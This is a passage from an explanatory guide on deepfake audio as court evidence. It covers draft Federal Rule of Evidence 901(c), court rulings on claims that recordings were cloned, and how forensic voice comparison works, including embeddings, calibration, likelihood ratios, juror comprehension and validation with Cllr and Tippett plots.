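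- The false alarm rate and the miss rate, separately, on recordings that resemble the disputed one in length, language, noise and codec, with the number of recordings behind each rate.
- The generators that the validation covered and their dates, so that a reader can see whether it included current ones.
- The results of every detector the examiner tried, including any that disagreed.
- Other explanations for the score, and what the examiner did to test them.
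- A conclusion about the strength of the evidence, preferably a likelihood ratio, without a claim about the probability that the recording is fake.

If no published test resembles the case, the laboratory can create its own. It can record genuine speech on the same model of phone, send it through the same app, and process cloned speech the same way. A detector that flags none of 20 genuine recordings could still have a false alarm rate of almost 14%, since a detector with that rate would flag none of 20 about 5% of the time. If it flags none of 60, this upper limit falls to about 5%.

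The examiner should also check evidence other than the audio itself. Lars Daniel, a digital forensic examiner whose article appears in the committee's agenda book, considers examining the source device the only consistently reliable method when authenticity is seriously disputed. He was writing about images and video, but his reasoning also applies to voicemail. A voicemail should match the phone's call log, message database and backups, as well as the carrier's records. A message with no matching entries is suspicious whatever the detector's score. Matching entries show that a call came in, but the caller may still have played a cloned voice.

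### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

In the custody dispute mentioned at the start, a father offers a voicemail in which the mother threatens him. Suppose she says her voice was cloned. Under the current federal standard, which many states copy, he can authenticate the message by testifying that he recognizes her voice.

The draft Rule 901(c) in Furman's report would add two steps. The mother would first have to present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication" by generative AI. This is the same low threshold that Rule 901(a) sets for authenticity, but simply calling the voicemail a deepfake would not meet it.

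If she meets that threshold, the father must show the judge that the voicemail is more likely than not authentic. Recognizing her voice will usually not be enough at this step, because a good clone would fool him. If the judge admits the voicemail, the mother can still argue to the jury that it is fake.

The draft requires a party who alleges fabrication to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court excuses the party from doing so. It also applies to items that normally need no outside proof of authenticity, such as newspapers. It does not cover edits made with ordinary software, which stay under the existing rule, and some committee members questioned that limit. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, pointed out that a fake may combine generative AI with other tools.

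### Why the committee is holding the draft back

The committee is waiting mainly because few courts have had to deal with the problem. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and 45% responded. Only 15 of the 931 respondents, or 1.6%, had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake. Among the others, 82% said they would require some initial showing before looking into such a claim, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended.

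These figures show that formal challenges are rare in federal court, but they don't measure how many fakes went unchallenged. Furman suggested that the issue may appear first in state courts, for example in family cases. One judge surveyed described a person who fabricated audiovisual evidence that led to someone else's indictment. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential informant supplied the material in a Texas case that the government later dropped. The docket has no ruling on authenticity, and nobody has established that AI was involved.

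The committee's members disagreed about how new the problem is. Some argued that judges have long handled forgeries under the existing rules and that offering fake evidence is already a crime. Shapiro warned that the draft might encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. Furman replied that AI fakes are easier to make and harder to detect than older forgeries, and that hearing a defendant's apparent voice has an unusual effect on a jury. He added that the draft could not take effect until December 1, 2028, even if the committee published it in summer 2026.

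The law professor Ed Cheng makes a more basic objection, that no special rule is necessary. In an essay quoted in the agenda book, he argues that if fakes become common, jurors will stop trusting recordings on their own and will judge them by the witness who presents them. According to a note in the agenda book, however, jurors may be fooled for a long time before they adjust. The note is more convincing in the short run, because the skepticism of later juries doesn't help a defendant already convicted on a cloned voice.

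The committee chose to hear from technologists and litigators at its fall meeting before going further. The Taiwanese newspaper 台灣大紀元 reported in *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026) that OpenAI told the US judiciary on October 15 that even continued progress might not produce a scientific method for deciding whether a recording is AI-generated. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that Meta joined OpenAI in warning that deepfakes could cause difficulty for courts. If OpenAI is right, neither the mother nor the father can count on a detector, and the dispute will depend mostly on phones, records and witnesses. Law360 attributes the slow progress of the AI evidence rules to worries about burdens on litigators, the pace of technology and the definition of AI itself.

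### How courts have ruled on deepfake claims

Courts have mostly rejected claims that a recording is fake when they rest only on the existence of deepfake technology. In *State v. Amyda*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided on October 9, 2026, a woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that made the video. The court held that her testimony was enough to authenticate it (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The defense had cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

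An Ontario court took a similar view in *R. v. Medow* (2025). It accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage. In *R. v. Cheng* (2025), the court treated the possibility of manipulation as a reason to consider carefully how much weight electronic records deserve. The two decisions are compatible because a judge may admit a recording and still give it little weight.

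*Amyda* is an imperfect guide for audio. The woman could compare many details of the video with things she knew, such as the room and the tattoo. Someone listening to a voicemail may have only the voice to compare, and that is what a cloning program copies.

That problem arose in *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal case in Virginia about enforcing a settlement. The plaintiff offered a recording of a phone call, and the defendant said that the voice was a deepfake. After an evidentiary hearing, the court found the recording authentic because a witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it. According to the note on the case in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules agenda book, however, deepfakes can fool people who know the speaker's voice. The ruling follows the present rule correctly, but identification by such a witness is a weak way to detect a cloned voice. Under the draft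 rule, the result could have been different if the defendant had produced some evidence of fabrication. The result in *Amyda* would probably have been the same under the draft rule, because the defense had no such evidence.

Other courts have been more willing to doubt recordings. A New York appellate court excluded a video because it might be a deepfake and the proponent had not adequately authenticated it. The dissent complained that the majority was making proponents prove in every case that their evidence was not fake. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California court found that videos appeared to be AI-generated and ended the case by ruling against the party who had offered them. According to the agenda book, the fakery was unusually bad, and the court acknowledged that it lacked the tools to judge less obvious fakes.

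Thapliyal (2026), in *AI-Generated Voice Claim*, reported in September that the Delhi High Court had directed a public laboratory, India's Central Forensic Science Laboratory, to examine whether a recording of an alleged extortion call was AI-generated. The real estate company BPTP had submitted the recording. A referral like this spares the parties from finding rival experts, but it helps only if the laboratory has a validated method. The laboratory's report also needs to state error rates, as any other expert's report does.

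According to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the Canadian Judicial Council's 2026 guidance is not binding and applies existing law. The Council asks judges to consider authentication, reliability and weight separately, and to distinguish a challenge to the file from a challenge to what the file shows. Logs and metadata cannot settle the second kind of challenge.

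The guidance also tells judges to find out who is vouching for the recording. A witness who says "I received this from another person" has shown only that he has a file. The Council accepts detectors for screening but not as conclusive proof, and it wants expert evidence on the method and error rates of any detector a party relies on. Judges should not trust their own ability to spot a fake either, since the flaws that reveal one today may disappear.

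### When a genuine recording is called fake

The more people know about voice cloning, the easier it becomes for someone caught on a genuine recording to claim it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. The Canadian guidance treats this risk as equal to that of fabricated evidence, and advises judges not to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, nor to dismiss it without consideration.

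A bare denial deserves little weight because people deny genuine recordings as well as fake ones. Suppose 95% of people would call a fake recording fake, and 50% would call a genuine one fake. The denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9, which raises a 2% probability of fakery to about 3.7%.

Detectors can make the problem worse by making a false denial look scientific. A party who runs a genuine recording through five detectors, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has about a 23% chance of getting at least one false alarm if the detectors' errors are independent. The party can then show the court only that result, and a court that doesn't know about the other four will greatly overestimate its value.

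US judges already have some control over arguments of this kind. The draft note to Rule 901(c) cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defense had not connected it to the messages in the case. It also cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which a court overturned a judgment for the defendant after defense counsel told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

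### Challenging a recording without an expert

The first step of the draft rule keeps unsupported claims of fakery from delaying every trial. Its fairness to a party without money depends on what judges accept as evidence, and the committee was unsure. Shapiro asked how anyone could make the required showing if AI fakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's rules, answered that a party can use circumstantial evidence, such as the device a recording came from or its place among other files. Furman worried instead that a defendant might meet the burden fairly easily by swearing that he was not the person in the recording.

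Suppose the mother in the custody case cannot afford an expert. She can swear that she never made the call, but denials are easy to make, and the first step would filter out very little if one were enough. She can also offer her phone bill, which shows no call that evening, and testimony from a colleague who was with her at the time. If the father produces only a forwarded copy and says he has lost the phone, she can cite that too. The Canadian guidance recognizes similar grounds: unexplained edits, gaps in a file's history, a missing original, or a reason to fabricate. A judge who accepts such evidence can find the burden met without a technical report.

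A detector could strengthen her case. If the other evidence put the chance that the recording is fake at 20%, a positive result from the detector with 5% error rates would raise it to about 83%. But she would need an expert to establish the detector's error rates for phone recordings, and she cannot afford one. CivAI warns that parties without the money for experts could be at a disadvantage if courts start to require forensic investigations.

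The other party often holds the most useful evidence. The father has the phone, the voicemail account and perhaps a subscription to a voice-cloning service. The mother may fail at the first step because he has withheld or destroyed what she needs. The Canadian guidance encourages parties to preserve files in their native format and disclose them early when a dispute about authenticity is foreseeable. The draft US rule does not require this, so she would depend on ordinary discovery, which is hard to use without a lawyer.

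The second step can be just as hard on a proponent with little money. If the voicemail is genuine but the father cannot afford an expert, and the mother hires one who reports a high detector score, he has to prove authenticity to the higher standard. His testimony that he knows her voice will probably not be enough. A victim of threats who forwarded the recording and then deleted the original would also struggle to meet that standard.

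The first step is fair if judges accept ordinary factual evidence and order the other side to hand over the original before ruling, but not if they expect an expert report in practice when the rule's text does not require one. Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706, and public funds can pay for a defense expert when a criminal defendant cannot. In most civil and family cases the parties have to pay for experts, so a court may do better to start by asking, at no cost, who made the recording, on what device, and where that device is now.

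## How software compares two voices

Suppose a kidnapper makes a 40-second ransom call from a mobile phone beside a busy road, and the police suspect a man named Hale. They have a 20-minute recording of his interview in a quiet room. Both sides accept that the recordings are genuine but disagree about whether Hale made the call.

Hale's voice would differ somewhat between the two recordings even if he made the call. People speak differently when they are tired, angry or talking over traffic, and the phone and the room change the sound further. In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that current evidence does not support the idea of a stable, unique "voiceprint", although US federal law still gives a voice print as an example of unique biometric data. An examiner therefore can't look for an exact match, and should instead ask how much more probable the similarities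 are if Hale made the call than if somebody else did.

### The two hypotheses and the relevant population

Before running any software, the examiner states two hypotheses. The same-speaker hypothesis is that Hale made the ransom call. The different-speaker hypothesis is that somebody else made it, and the examiner has to define the group that person could come from, called the relevant population. Here it might be adult men with the caller's accent, and the examiner would want recordings of such men speaking on mobile phones.

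*Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison and Enzinger, 2019) suggests defining the population by features that are obvious from the questioned recording and that neither side is likely to dispute, usually the speaker's sex, language and broad accent. The different-speaker hypothesis is about people other than Hale, so Hale's characteristics do not define the population.

A simulated example using only average pitch shows why the population matters. The voice on the questioned recording averages 99 Hz. At 99 Hz, a statistical model of the known speaker's pitch has a value of 0.0279, and a model of the population's pitch has a value of 0.0089. Dividing the first value by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.1. With the same two recordings, the ratio rises to 6.7 if the population's average pitch is 10 Hz higher, because a voice at 99 Hz is then rarer, and falls to 1.9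 if the average is 10 Hz lower.

Using a sample of the wrong sex would distort the result much more. If the caller and Hale both have an ordinary male pitch of 120 Hz and the examiner compares them with a sample of women, their pitch will look rare and the ratio will be large. But that ratio compares Hale with a random woman, which doesn't help if everyone agrees the caller was a man.

Other mistakes are harder to notice. If the caller has a Glasgow accent and the sample consists of men from London, features that most Glaswegians share will count as evidence against Hale. If Hale's defense is that his brother made the call, a comparison with strangers does not address it, because brothers can sound alike. The report should state the population and describe the sample so that the judge can decide whether they suit the case.

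### Selecting and measuring the speech

The examiner next checks that both recordings are clean enough and contain enough speech for the system to compare. A 40-second call may contain only 15 seconds of the kidnapper's voice once the examiner removes the pauses and the other person's replies.

Software can do much of this selection. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Models in Forensic Voice Comparison*, explain that the simplest speech detectors keep the louder parts of a recording, so they may keep the noise of a passing truck. A program called a diarizer identifies which stretches belong to which speaker, but it can also make mistakes. If a few seconds of the victim's father's speech remain in the sample, the system will compare Hale with a mixture of two men. The examiner should check the selection by ear and finish it before seeing any score, because after seeing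 one it is easy to find reasons to drop the stretches that sound least like Hale.

The software then measures the selected speech in windows of about 20 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. For each window it does the following:

1. It calculates how much energy the sound has at each frequency.
2. It adds up the energy in overlapping bands, for example 26 of them, and takes the logarithm of each total.
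3. It summarizes the shape of the resulting curve in about 14 numbers, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

Fifteen seconds of speech produces about 1,500 of these sets of numbers. The software usually leaves out overall loudness, which depends on how far the speaker was from the microphone. The examiner can also limit the measurements to the frequencies a phone line carries. Otherwise, high frequencies present in the interview but missing from the call could look like a difference between two speakers.

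Microphones and phone lines also strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. If this effect stays constant, it shifts each coefficient by a fixed amount throughout the recording, because the coefficients are calculated from the logarithms of the energies. Subtracting each coefficient's average therefore removes the effect. The subtraction also removes the speaker's own average, which is useful information, so it tends to make results worse if both recordings came through the same equipment. Feature warping can handle slowly changing effects by ranking each value against those in the surrounding three seconds or so. Neither method removes every difference between a roadside call and a quiet interview.

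### Turning a recording into a vector

The interview produces many more measurements than the call. To compare the two recordings, a neural network converts each into a speaker embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that has the same length however long the recording is.

Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues describe a common type called the x-vector. The developer trains a network to tell several thousand speakers apart, using several recordings of each person and adding noise, echo and compression to some copies. One layer takes the average and standard deviation of its inputs over the whole recording, so the recording's length no longer matters. Later layers condense these values into a few hundred numbers. The final layer assigns the recording to one of the training speakers. Hale is not among them, so the system ignores that layer and uses the condensed numbers as a description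 of his voice.

The training is meant to preserve differences between speakers and suppress differences between recordings, but it only partly succeeds. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* reviews research that found that embeddings also contain information about recording conditions, and that systems with excellent benchmark results can do much worse on unfamiliar material. Recordings of two men using the same poor phone may therefore produce embeddings that are too similar. The examiner rarely trains the network but does choose the system, and should find out what languages and kinds of recording the developer trained it on.

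A further correction works on the embeddings themselves. The software takes recordings of many people, each recorded several times in different conditions, and finds the combinations of numbers that vary a lot between people but little within one person's recordings. It keeps only those combinations, which might reduce 400 numbers to 50. If all these recordings are clean, the software cannot identify the effects of road noise.

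### Scoring the pair

The simplest score is cosine similarity, which treats the two embeddings as arrows and measures the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions in the two embeddings, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

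Cosine similarity measures how alike two voices are, but not their typicality, which is how common such voices are in the population. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues warn that later calibration cannot fix this omission. One version of the system in *Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023) scores pairs of recordings by cosine similarity alone. Another first adjusts the questioned recording's embedding using the 100 training recordings most similar to it, which may restore some information about typicality.

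A different scoring method, probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), considers similarity and typicality together:

score = P(both embeddings | same speaker) ÷ P(both embeddings | different speakers)

Suppose each recording is represented by one number, and speakers average 0, with a variance of 1 between speakers and 0.25 between recordings of the same speaker. For recordings at −0.25 and 0.25, PLDA gives a ratio of only 1.4, because many speakers are near the middle. For pairs that are just as close together, the ratio is 2.4 at −1.5 and −1.0, and 8.3 at −2.5 and −2.0, where voices are rare.

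### Calibrating the score

Even a PLDA score needs calibration before it is a reliable likelihood ratio, because the model makes simplifying assumptions and has limited data. To calibrate it, the examiner runs the system on many pairs of recordings from the relevant population, some from the same speaker and some from different speakers. In each pair, one recording should resemble the ransom call and the other the interview. None of the recordings should have been used earlier to train the system.

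In an example from Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, same-speaker pairs have an average score of 0.5 and different-speaker pairs an average of −1.5. Both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At a score of 0.5, the same-speaker curve has a height of 0.399 and the different-speaker curve a height of 0.054, so the likelihood ratio is 7.39. The whole conversion reduces to one line:

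natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio = 1 + 2 × score

Examiners usually fit this line by logistic regression, which copes better with scores that do not follow neat bell curves.

Suppose those pairs were all clean recordings, and that traffic noise and phone compression raise the different-speaker average to −0.5 but leave the same-speaker average and the spread unchanged. The correct line then sets the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio equal to the score, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of only 1.65. By using clean recordings, the examiner has overstated the evidence against Hale more than fourfold.

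A system that is well calibrated on average may still be poorly calibrated for a particular person. *CoLMbo-SV* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hughes and colleagues in which a forensic system performed well overall but gave much worse ratios for a minority of speakers.

An examiner's choice of population and recordings can bias the result, even though software calculates it. OSAC's *Essential scientific literature for human-supervised automatic approaches to forensic speaker recognition* (2021) advises examiners to make these choices without knowing how they will affect the output. An examiner who tries three populations and reports only the highest ratio has ignored this advice.

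### Listening, spectrograms and phonetic measurement

Many examiners do not rely on an automatic system. In the latest international survey that OSAC cites, about 60% of practitioners combined trained listening with acoustic measurement, although use of automatic systems had risen considerably since 2011.

A phonetician can hear things a general-purpose score does not report separately, such as a regional accent, a breathy voice or a habit of pausing in odd places. Different accents are good evidence of different speakers, because few people can speak in two. But listening is subjective, and an examiner who knows which voice is the suspect's may hear what he expects. One safeguard is blind grouping, in which a colleague mixes unlabeled clips of the caller, Hale and similar-sounding men, and the examiner sorts them by speaker.

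Spectrogram reading is the discredited "voiceprint" technique. Its promoter, Lawrence Kersta, reported 99.65% correct identifications in 1962, but he used isolated words and recordings made at about the same time. In a 2016 INTERPOL survey, 21 of the 44 police agencies with voice comparison capabilities still reported using spectrograms, either alone or combined with listening.

Acoustic-phonetic examiners usually measure the pitch and formants of particular sounds. They may judge the results by eye or put them into a statistical model that produces a likelihood ratio. The measurements are easier to explain to a jury than an embedding, but they take a lot of skilled labor, and phone lines distort some of them. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues favor automatic systems and cite several studies in which acoustic-phonetic methods performed much worse. OSAC does not recommend one method over another.

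Some experts run the software and then adjust its result after listening to the recordings. The adjustment may be sensible, but tests of the software alone do not show how accurate the adjusted conclusion is. The expert should also report the software's original ratio.

### From a likelihood ratio to a probability

Suppose the system gives Hale a likelihood ratio of 100, and the other evidence leaves him and 1,000 other men equally likely to have made the call. The prior odds that he is the caller are 1 to 1,000:

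1/1,000 × 100 = 1/10

The posterior odds are 1 to 10, so the probability that Hale made the call is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. It is so low because other men could fit the findings too. If the caller's voice were certain to produce findings this strong, and 1 in 100 other men would also produce them, about 10 of the 1,000 other men would fit as well as Hale, making him one of 11.

An expert who reports a likelihood ratio of 100 as a "99% match" commits the prosecutor's fallacy by treating the ratio as the odds that the two voices belong to the same person. Odds of 100 to 1 equal a probability of 100 ÷ 101, or about 99%, but that figure is correct only if the odds were even before anyone compared the voices. The table shows how much the probability depends on the prior odds at this likelihood ratio.

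| Prior odds that Hale is the caller | Posterior odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 to 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

A "99% match" may also be a cosine similarity of 0.99 with a percent sign added. That number is not a probability at all.

Leaving the prior odds to the court also avoids double counting. An expert who took Hale's phone records into account would give the jury the same evidence twice, once in the records and once in the voice result. Knowing about the records might also influence the expert's choices during the analysis. If experts picked their own prior odds, one who started from even odds would report 99% and one who started from 1 to 1,000 would report 9%, even though they agreed completely about the recordings.

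An unqualified "identification" is even worse because, as Morrison and Enzinger point out, it expresses certainty, so logically no alibi could count against it. Half of the 44 agencies in the INTERPOL survey reported conclusions as identification, exclusion or inconclusive.

### Whether jurors understand the ratio

Leaving the prior to jurors works only if they can use the likelihood ratio, and experiments suggest that most cannot. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers on how laypeople understand likelihood ratios. In many of the studies, participants gave the odds of guilt, or of a common source, before and after they received the forensic evidence. Dividing the later odds by the earlier ones gives the likelihood ratio that a participant effectively used.

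Participants nearly always gave the evidence too little weight. When the stated ratio was 1 million, the median effective ratio was often below 10. *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the National Association of Science Writers, describes an experiment in which mock jurors found ratios of 450 and 495,000 similarly incriminating. People also sometimes take weak support for one hypothesis as support for the other. A ratio of 4.5, which slightly favors the prosecution, can therefore help the defense.

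Explaining the ratio does not seem to help much. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed participants videos of expert testimony, with or without an explanation. According to the 2025 review, 7 of the 232 participants who heard the explanation updated their odds correctly, compared with 2 of the 272 who did not hear it. Those counts leave out participants who started from even odds, because for them the correct answer and the prosecutor's fallacy give the same number. The explanation did not make answers consistent with the fallacy less common.

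Some of this apparent misunderstanding may be distrust. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, a survey of 897 mock jurors, participants were more skeptical of voice comparison than of fingerprints and gave fewer guilty verdicts. Distrust can be reasonable, because laboratories can make mistakes such as mixing up files. A juror who thinks a laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting a very strong result should not treat a stated ratio of 1 million as much more than 1,000. To treat it as only 10, she would have to put that chance at about 1 in 10.

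These findings are a good reason to look for better ways of presenting ratios, but not to replace them with a probability that Hale is the caller. That probability would be easier to understand, but the expert would have to invent a prior to calculate it. The reviewers found no format that consistently worked better. Participants also gave too little weight to verbal statements of support and to random-match probabilities (the chance that a random person would match). A table of priors and posteriors may help a judge or lawyer who has time to study it, but mock jurors given one still gave the evidence too little weight on average.

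### Wording the conclusion

Many laboratories translate the ratio into words. On one scale in the 2025 review, based on European guidance, a ratio from 100 up to 1,000 means the findings are "appreciably more probable" under one hypothesis than the other. On a companion scale, the same range means "moderately strong support". Most UK forensic phoneticians have used support statements since 2015, but the reviewers object that these statements leave out how probable the findings are under each hypothesis.

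Both scales also hide differences. Ratios of 100 and 999 get the same label, while 99 and 100 get different ones. It is therefore best to give the number first whenever the expert has calculated one. Hale's report might say:

> I compared the voice on the ransom call with Mr. Hale's voice in his police interview. The findings are about 100 times more probable if Mr. Hale made the call than if another man with the same regional accent made it. I have not assessed the probability that Mr. Hale made the call, which also depends on the other evidence in the case.

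The report should avoid "match", which suggests that no other voice would fit, and "consistent with", which doesn't indicate how many other voices would fit. If the ratio were 0.01, the expert should say just as directly that the findings are 100 times more probable if another man made the call than if Hale did.

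## Validating voice comparison for the conditions of a case

Suppose the brochure for the software that gave Hale a likelihood ratio of 100 describes it as "99% accurate". That may be true of the vendor's test recordings, which probably came from a public benchmark such as VoxCeleb, a large collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube. According to *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (2026), current systems make very few errors on such benchmarks when the training and test conditions match, but their performance is fragile when a person speaks a different language in each recording. The kidnapper's call was made beside a busy road and contains about 15 seconds of speech, so the software's accuracy on celebrity interviews is a poor guide to its accuracy on the call.

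Accuracy is also a poor measure of a system that produces likelihood ratios, because it counts a ratio of 2 the same as a ratio of 2,000. It also depends on which speakers are in the test. Many pairs of strangers are easy to tell apart because they sound quite different, but the suspects whose recordings detectives send to a laboratory usually sound at least somewhat like the caller.

Yang and colleagues advise limiting claims about a speaker's identity to conditions in which someone has measured the system's performance. This measurement, called validation, uses recordings whose speakers are known.

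### The 2021 consensus

*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) provides the main guidance. It has 13 authors, two of them anonymous, and seven further supporters. They include university researchers, scientists from the German federal police and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, and a member of a Dutch prosecutor's office. The work began with a two-day meeting in 2019. The organizers invited 21 people, and 12 attended in person or by video.

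The document's recommendations have no legal force. They cover only the use in court of systems that calculate a numerical likelihood ratio from measurements and a statistical model, not investigative leads or an examiner's judgment by ear. Since most practitioners still combine listening with acoustic measurement, an opponent can fairly argue that the document reflects agreement within only one part of the field. However, its main recommendations would make sense for any method, because an expert who listens can also be tested on recordings like those in the case.

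### Test recordings that resemble the case

The examiner first tells the court which two hypotheses and which relevant population the comparison uses, and describes the conditions of both recordings. These conditions include noise, equipment, the speaker's state, the amount of speech and the time between the recordings.

The laboratory then needs many same-speaker and different-speaker pairs that imitate the two recordings in the case, as it does for calibration. For Hale, each test speaker would be a man with the caller's accent. One recording in each pair would be 15 seconds of speech on a mobile phone beside traffic, and the other would be a long interview in a quiet room on another day. The system must have no access to the labels that show which pairs share a speaker.

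Few laboratories have a collection of recordings that match the conditions of a case, so they often take clean recordings and use software to add noise and imitate a phone line. This works fairly well for codecs but less well for a noisy street, because people raise their voices over real noise, and adding noise afterward does not reproduce that change.

Test speakers should not appear in the recordings used to train or calibrate the system, because that would make the system look more accurate than it is. Laboratories that are short of recordings can use cross-validation. Before the system compares each pair of speakers, the laboratory recalculates the calibration without any recordings of either speaker.

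Morrison and colleagues ask for a sufficient number of speakers but set no minimum, so the examiner has to decide how many are enough. A test with 78 speakers can produce thousands of different-speaker pairs, because each speaker can be paired with every other, but only 78 same-speaker results if each person contributes one. Even if none of those 78 results were badly wrong, the true rate of such errors could still be almost 4%.

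The examiner makes a subjective judgment about whether the test recordings are close enough to the conditions of the case. Morrison and colleagues accept this because a judgment made before the comparison leaves less room for bias than one made at the end. The examiner should tell the court that it is a judgment, explain the reasons for it, and describe the data well enough for another expert to disagree. Measured differences in noise level, duration or frequency range can support the decision.

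A laboratory can validate a system in advance for common conditions and reuse the validation report in later cases with those conditions. If a new case's conditions fall between those covered by two existing reports, the examiner can estimate the system's performance from both and explain how. If the existing reports don't cover the conditions in either way, the laboratory has to run a new validation. If it cannot get suitable recordings for that, the examiner should not compare the voices.

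Stopping may be hard to accept in practice. In a conference abstract published by IAFPA (2026), Sonia Cenceschi and colleagues write that Italian experts often rely on software alone, although recordings that represent Italy's many regional accents are rarely available and nobody can collect them in time for a trial. They propose replacing the calculated ratio with a structured expert assessment and a verbal scale of support. They are right that software can return a precise number from unsuitable data. But an expert who judges how common a Sicilian vowel is needs the same missing information, which a verbal scale does not supply.

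### Scoring a system with Cllr

The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, summarizes a validation in one number. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), a study of written texts, calls it the established standard for forensic comparisons of speech and writing. It gives each likelihood ratio (LR) in the test a penalty, which is small if the ratio strongly favors the truth and large if it strongly favors the wrong answer:

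Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

The log₂ of a number is the power to which 2 must be raised to give that number. Suppose a validation has only two pairs of each kind.

| True answer | Likelihood ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 100 | log₂(1.01) = 0.014 |
| Same speaker | 10 | log₂(1.1) = 0.138 |
| Different speakers | 0.01 | log₂(1.01) = 0.014 |
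| Different speakers | 0.5 | log₂(1.5) = 0.585 |

The mean penalty is 0.076 for the same-speaker pairs and 0.300 for the different-speaker pairs. Half their sum gives a Cllr of about 0.19.

If the last ratio were 100 instead of 0.5, the system would strongly support the claim that two different people are one person. The penalty for that pair would rise to log₂(101), or 6.66, and Cllr would rise to about 1.7. One bad error would outweigh three good results, which is appropriate in court, where a wrong ratio of 100 can do far more damage than a wrong ratio of 2.

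A system that always gave a likelihood ratio of 1 would provide no information, because it would leave the prior odds unchanged. Every penalty would be log₂(2) = 1, so Cllr would also be 1. A Cllr above 1 means that, on average, the system's ratios are worse than no ratios at all.

Two hypothetical systems illustrate Cllr values below 1. A perfectly calibrated system that reported only likelihood ratios of 10 or 0.1, and supported the wrong conclusion once in every 11 comparisons, would have a Cllr of about 0.44. A perfectly calibrated system that reported only 100 or 0.01, and was wrong once in every 101 comparisons, would have a Cllr of about 0.08.

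### Reading a Tippett plot

A Tippett plot shows every likelihood ratio from the validation. The horizontal axis shows the ratio on a logarithmic scale. The value 1 is in the middle, and equal steps lead to 10, 100 and 1,000 on the right and to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 on the left. The vertical axis shows proportions from 0 to 1.

The curve that rises to the right shows the proportion of same-speaker pairs that received a given ratio or a lower one. The curve that rises to the left shows the proportion of different-speaker pairs that received a given ratio or a higher one. At a ratio of 1, the height of each curve is therefore the proportion of its pairs whose ratio did not support the correct conclusion.

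For Hale, the most useful figure is the height of the different-speaker curve at a ratio of 100. A height of 0.004 means that 4 in every 1,000 pairs of different men received a ratio of 100 or more. In a well-calibrated system, this proportion cannot exceed 1 in 100, apart from chance variation in the test, because a ratio of at least 100 must be at least 100 times as probable for same-speaker pairs as for different-speaker pairs, and a probability cannot exceed 1. If the height were 0.05, the system would be overstating the evidence against men like Hale.

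A good system's curves are far apart and cross low down, near a ratio of 1. If both curves are too far to the right, all the ratios are too large, which favors the prosecution. The ratios can also all be too far from 1, which exaggerates the evidence in both directions, or too close to 1, which understates it.

In an artificial example from Morrison and colleagues, calibrating a system's output lowers its Cllr from 1.068 to 0.698. Standard calibration does not change which pairs score higher than others, so the equal error rate stays the same. A vendor who reports only an equal error rate has therefore not shown that the system's likelihood ratios are sound.

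### Deciding whether the system is good enough

The consensus sets the pass mark at a Cllr of 1, which seems very lenient. Morrison and colleagues defend it by arguing that weak evidence is still evidence. Three independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 5 each have a combined ratio of 125, so a court that dismissed each of them as too weak would lose a lot of information.

This argument holds only if the system is well calibrated. A calibrated system with a Cllr of 0.95 will mostly produce ratios close to 1, which can do little harm. A badly calibrated one may exaggerate and still pass. For example, a system that gave every same-speaker pair a ratio of 100 and every different-speaker pair a ratio of 1 would have a Cllr of only 0.51, although its ratio of 1 should count as strong evidence of different speakers because only different-speaker pairs receive it. The examiner should also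 inspect the Tippett plot, tell the court about any sign of poor calibration, and stop if the results are not well calibrated.

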